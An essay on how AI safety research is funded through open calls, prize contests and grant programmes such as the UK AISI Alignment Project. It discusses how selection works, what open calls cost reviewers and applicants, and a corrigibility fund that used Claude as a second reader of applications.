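Averaging scores makes this worse. Suppose five judges score two proposals out of ten. The first gets 7 from everyone, and the second gets 10, 10, 5, 4 and 3. The first wins on average, 7.0 to 6.4, although two judges thought the second was superb. A funder could instead let each judge pick one proposal a year to fund, whatever the others think. More of these projects would probably fail, but a funder looking for a few exceptional results can accept that, as long as a failed project loses only the grant. The rule also works only if the judges differ, because five people with the same threat model will choose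 much the same favourites.

### Prize competitions in AI safety

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to make an AI system report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. It received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions. The problem suited a contest because judges could test a proposal by looking for a situation in which it would fail, regardless of who wrote it. None of the entries solved the problem, and the centre doesn't seem to have published figures on how many entrants were new to the field.

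In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran another contest, for essays that might change its thinking about AI risk, and awarded six prizes worth $225,000 in total. One winning essay argued that investors in financial markets don't expect transformative AI soon. Another estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems will deceive their trainers by default. Such essays could win tens of thousands of dollars, though a fellowship applicant with the same views might have scored badly on the MATS question about ranking the risks.

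At least two of the winners, Quintin Pope and Michael Cohen, already did AI safety research, so some of the dissent the contest rewarded came from people the field already knew. A contest also pays for an argument without giving its author any say in later decisions. If a prize-winner goes back to an unrelated job, the organisation has a new essay but its staff hasn't changed.

### The Alignment Project

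The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the largest recent open call for alignment research, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It started with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and later grew to £27 million. Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before the launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

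UK AISI tried to make the problem understandable to researchers in other disciplines. It sorted its research questions by field, so an economist could go straight to the economics questions, and deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Its advisers included Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, but also the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the psychologist Marcelo Mattar.

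UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 of all applications. The winners worked in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, will study how rules and incentives could help to control AI systems. Another, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, will try to make the results of training more predictable.

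These people come from outside AI safety, but they belong to the academic elite. Bergemann and Morris both hold named chairs. A third project that UK AISI highlighted comes from LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is one of the most cited computer scientists and an adviser to the Alignment Project. The published role of the Alignment Project's advisers is to guide its direction, and nothing suggests that Bengio judged LawZero's proposal. Still, the highlighted winners are better evidence that the call could reach new disciplines than that it could reach unknown people.

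The rules help to explain this. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, UK AISI welcomed people who had never considered alignment before, but it required applicants to name an eligible organisation, give reviewers their career history and list up to five relevant pieces of earlier work. Track record was part of one of the five criteria. The institute normally paid in arrears, which is easier for a university than for a new non-profit without savings.

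Newcomers probably also benefited from a rule that gave each shortlisted team four weeks to improve its proposal with an expert from the institute's network. A mathematician with a good idea could get help explaining why it mattered for alignment. A panel that didn't include the expert then assessed the revised proposal.

The winning projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Without knowing how many applications came from each of the 42 countries, we can't tell whether applicants from the other 34 did unusually badly. UK AISI also hasn't said how many winners were new to alignment. It has both figures, or could easily collect them, and publishing them would make the call much more useful as evidence.

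The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes another such programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute expects to run other academic grants, but a researcher who discovered alignment through the first call and spent months preparing for the second may have nowhere to submit the proposal.

### The costs of open calls

Open calls take a lot of reading. The first-stage form for the Alignment Project allowed about 1,200 words for the problem, the plan and the budget, so 800 applications could contain nearly a million words. The timetable allowed a week for this stage, and one person reading at 250 words a minute would need 64 hours to read them all once, not counting time to assess them.

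Losing applicants bear a larger burden. If each of the 740 unsuccessful teams spent two working days on its application, together they spent more than six years of work. A short first stage reduces this waste. Astralis Foundation's 2026 call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. The foundation promises that people who already have a project in mind can complete the first application in under an hour.

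Reviewers also have to deal with applications written by AI, both for jobs, as recruiters complained in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, and for grants. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* is by the sole manager of a new fund for research on *corrigibility*, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. The fund offered between $50,000 and $150,000 and drew over 100 applications, three-quarters of which the manager initially thought weren't promising.

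The manager counts obvious AI writing against an applicant because it often goes with low effort or a poor grasp of the subject. It may also come from someone who isn't fluent in English, or from a brilliant outsider who doesn't know how to write a convincing application. The manager regrets rejecting such people but hasn't found a way to avoid it. A ten-minute call might identify some of them, though the fund used calls only for a handful of finalists.

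The fund also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as a second reader. Claude separately assessed 93 of the applications using a draft of the manager's criteria. Its assessments changed the manager's mind in favor of someone they had dismissed in about 4% of cases, and against someone they had liked in about 9%. A second reader with the same criteria can catch careless mistakes, but it will probably share any blind spots in the criteria. To catch those, funders should give the second reader a different view of the problem.

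Anonymous or open selection also loses the information in references and reputations. The corrigibility fund's manager often finds who an applicant is more informative than what they wrote, since someone with a record of good work is much less likely to be a fraud. The manager also recognises that relying on this gives too much money to people who are already known and makes the field insular. Their ideal applicant is a relative outsider who had shown an interest in corrigibility before the fund existed. This is a sensible compromise, because an earlier blog post is evidence that someone cares about the subject, even if nobody in the field can vouch for them. But it excludes people who first hear of the problem from the call itself, such as the crystallographers in the InnoCentive contests.

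The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) takes direct applications for its fellowships, and its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) also invites readers to suggest people through a public referral form. A lecturer with no contacts in AI safety can therefore put forward a student, though how much this helps the student depends on how much weight the centre gives to a stranger's recommendation.

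A badly run programme can waste the excellent outsiders that an open call attracts. One programme on the hardest parts of alignment drew 298 applicants, including senior engineers from Nvidia and Meta, and about half of the applicants had PhDs. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organiser reports that the marketing went well but much of the programme went wrong, largely because of fixable mistakes. Newcomers who give up several weeks for a badly run programme may not come back, and they may tell their colleagues why.
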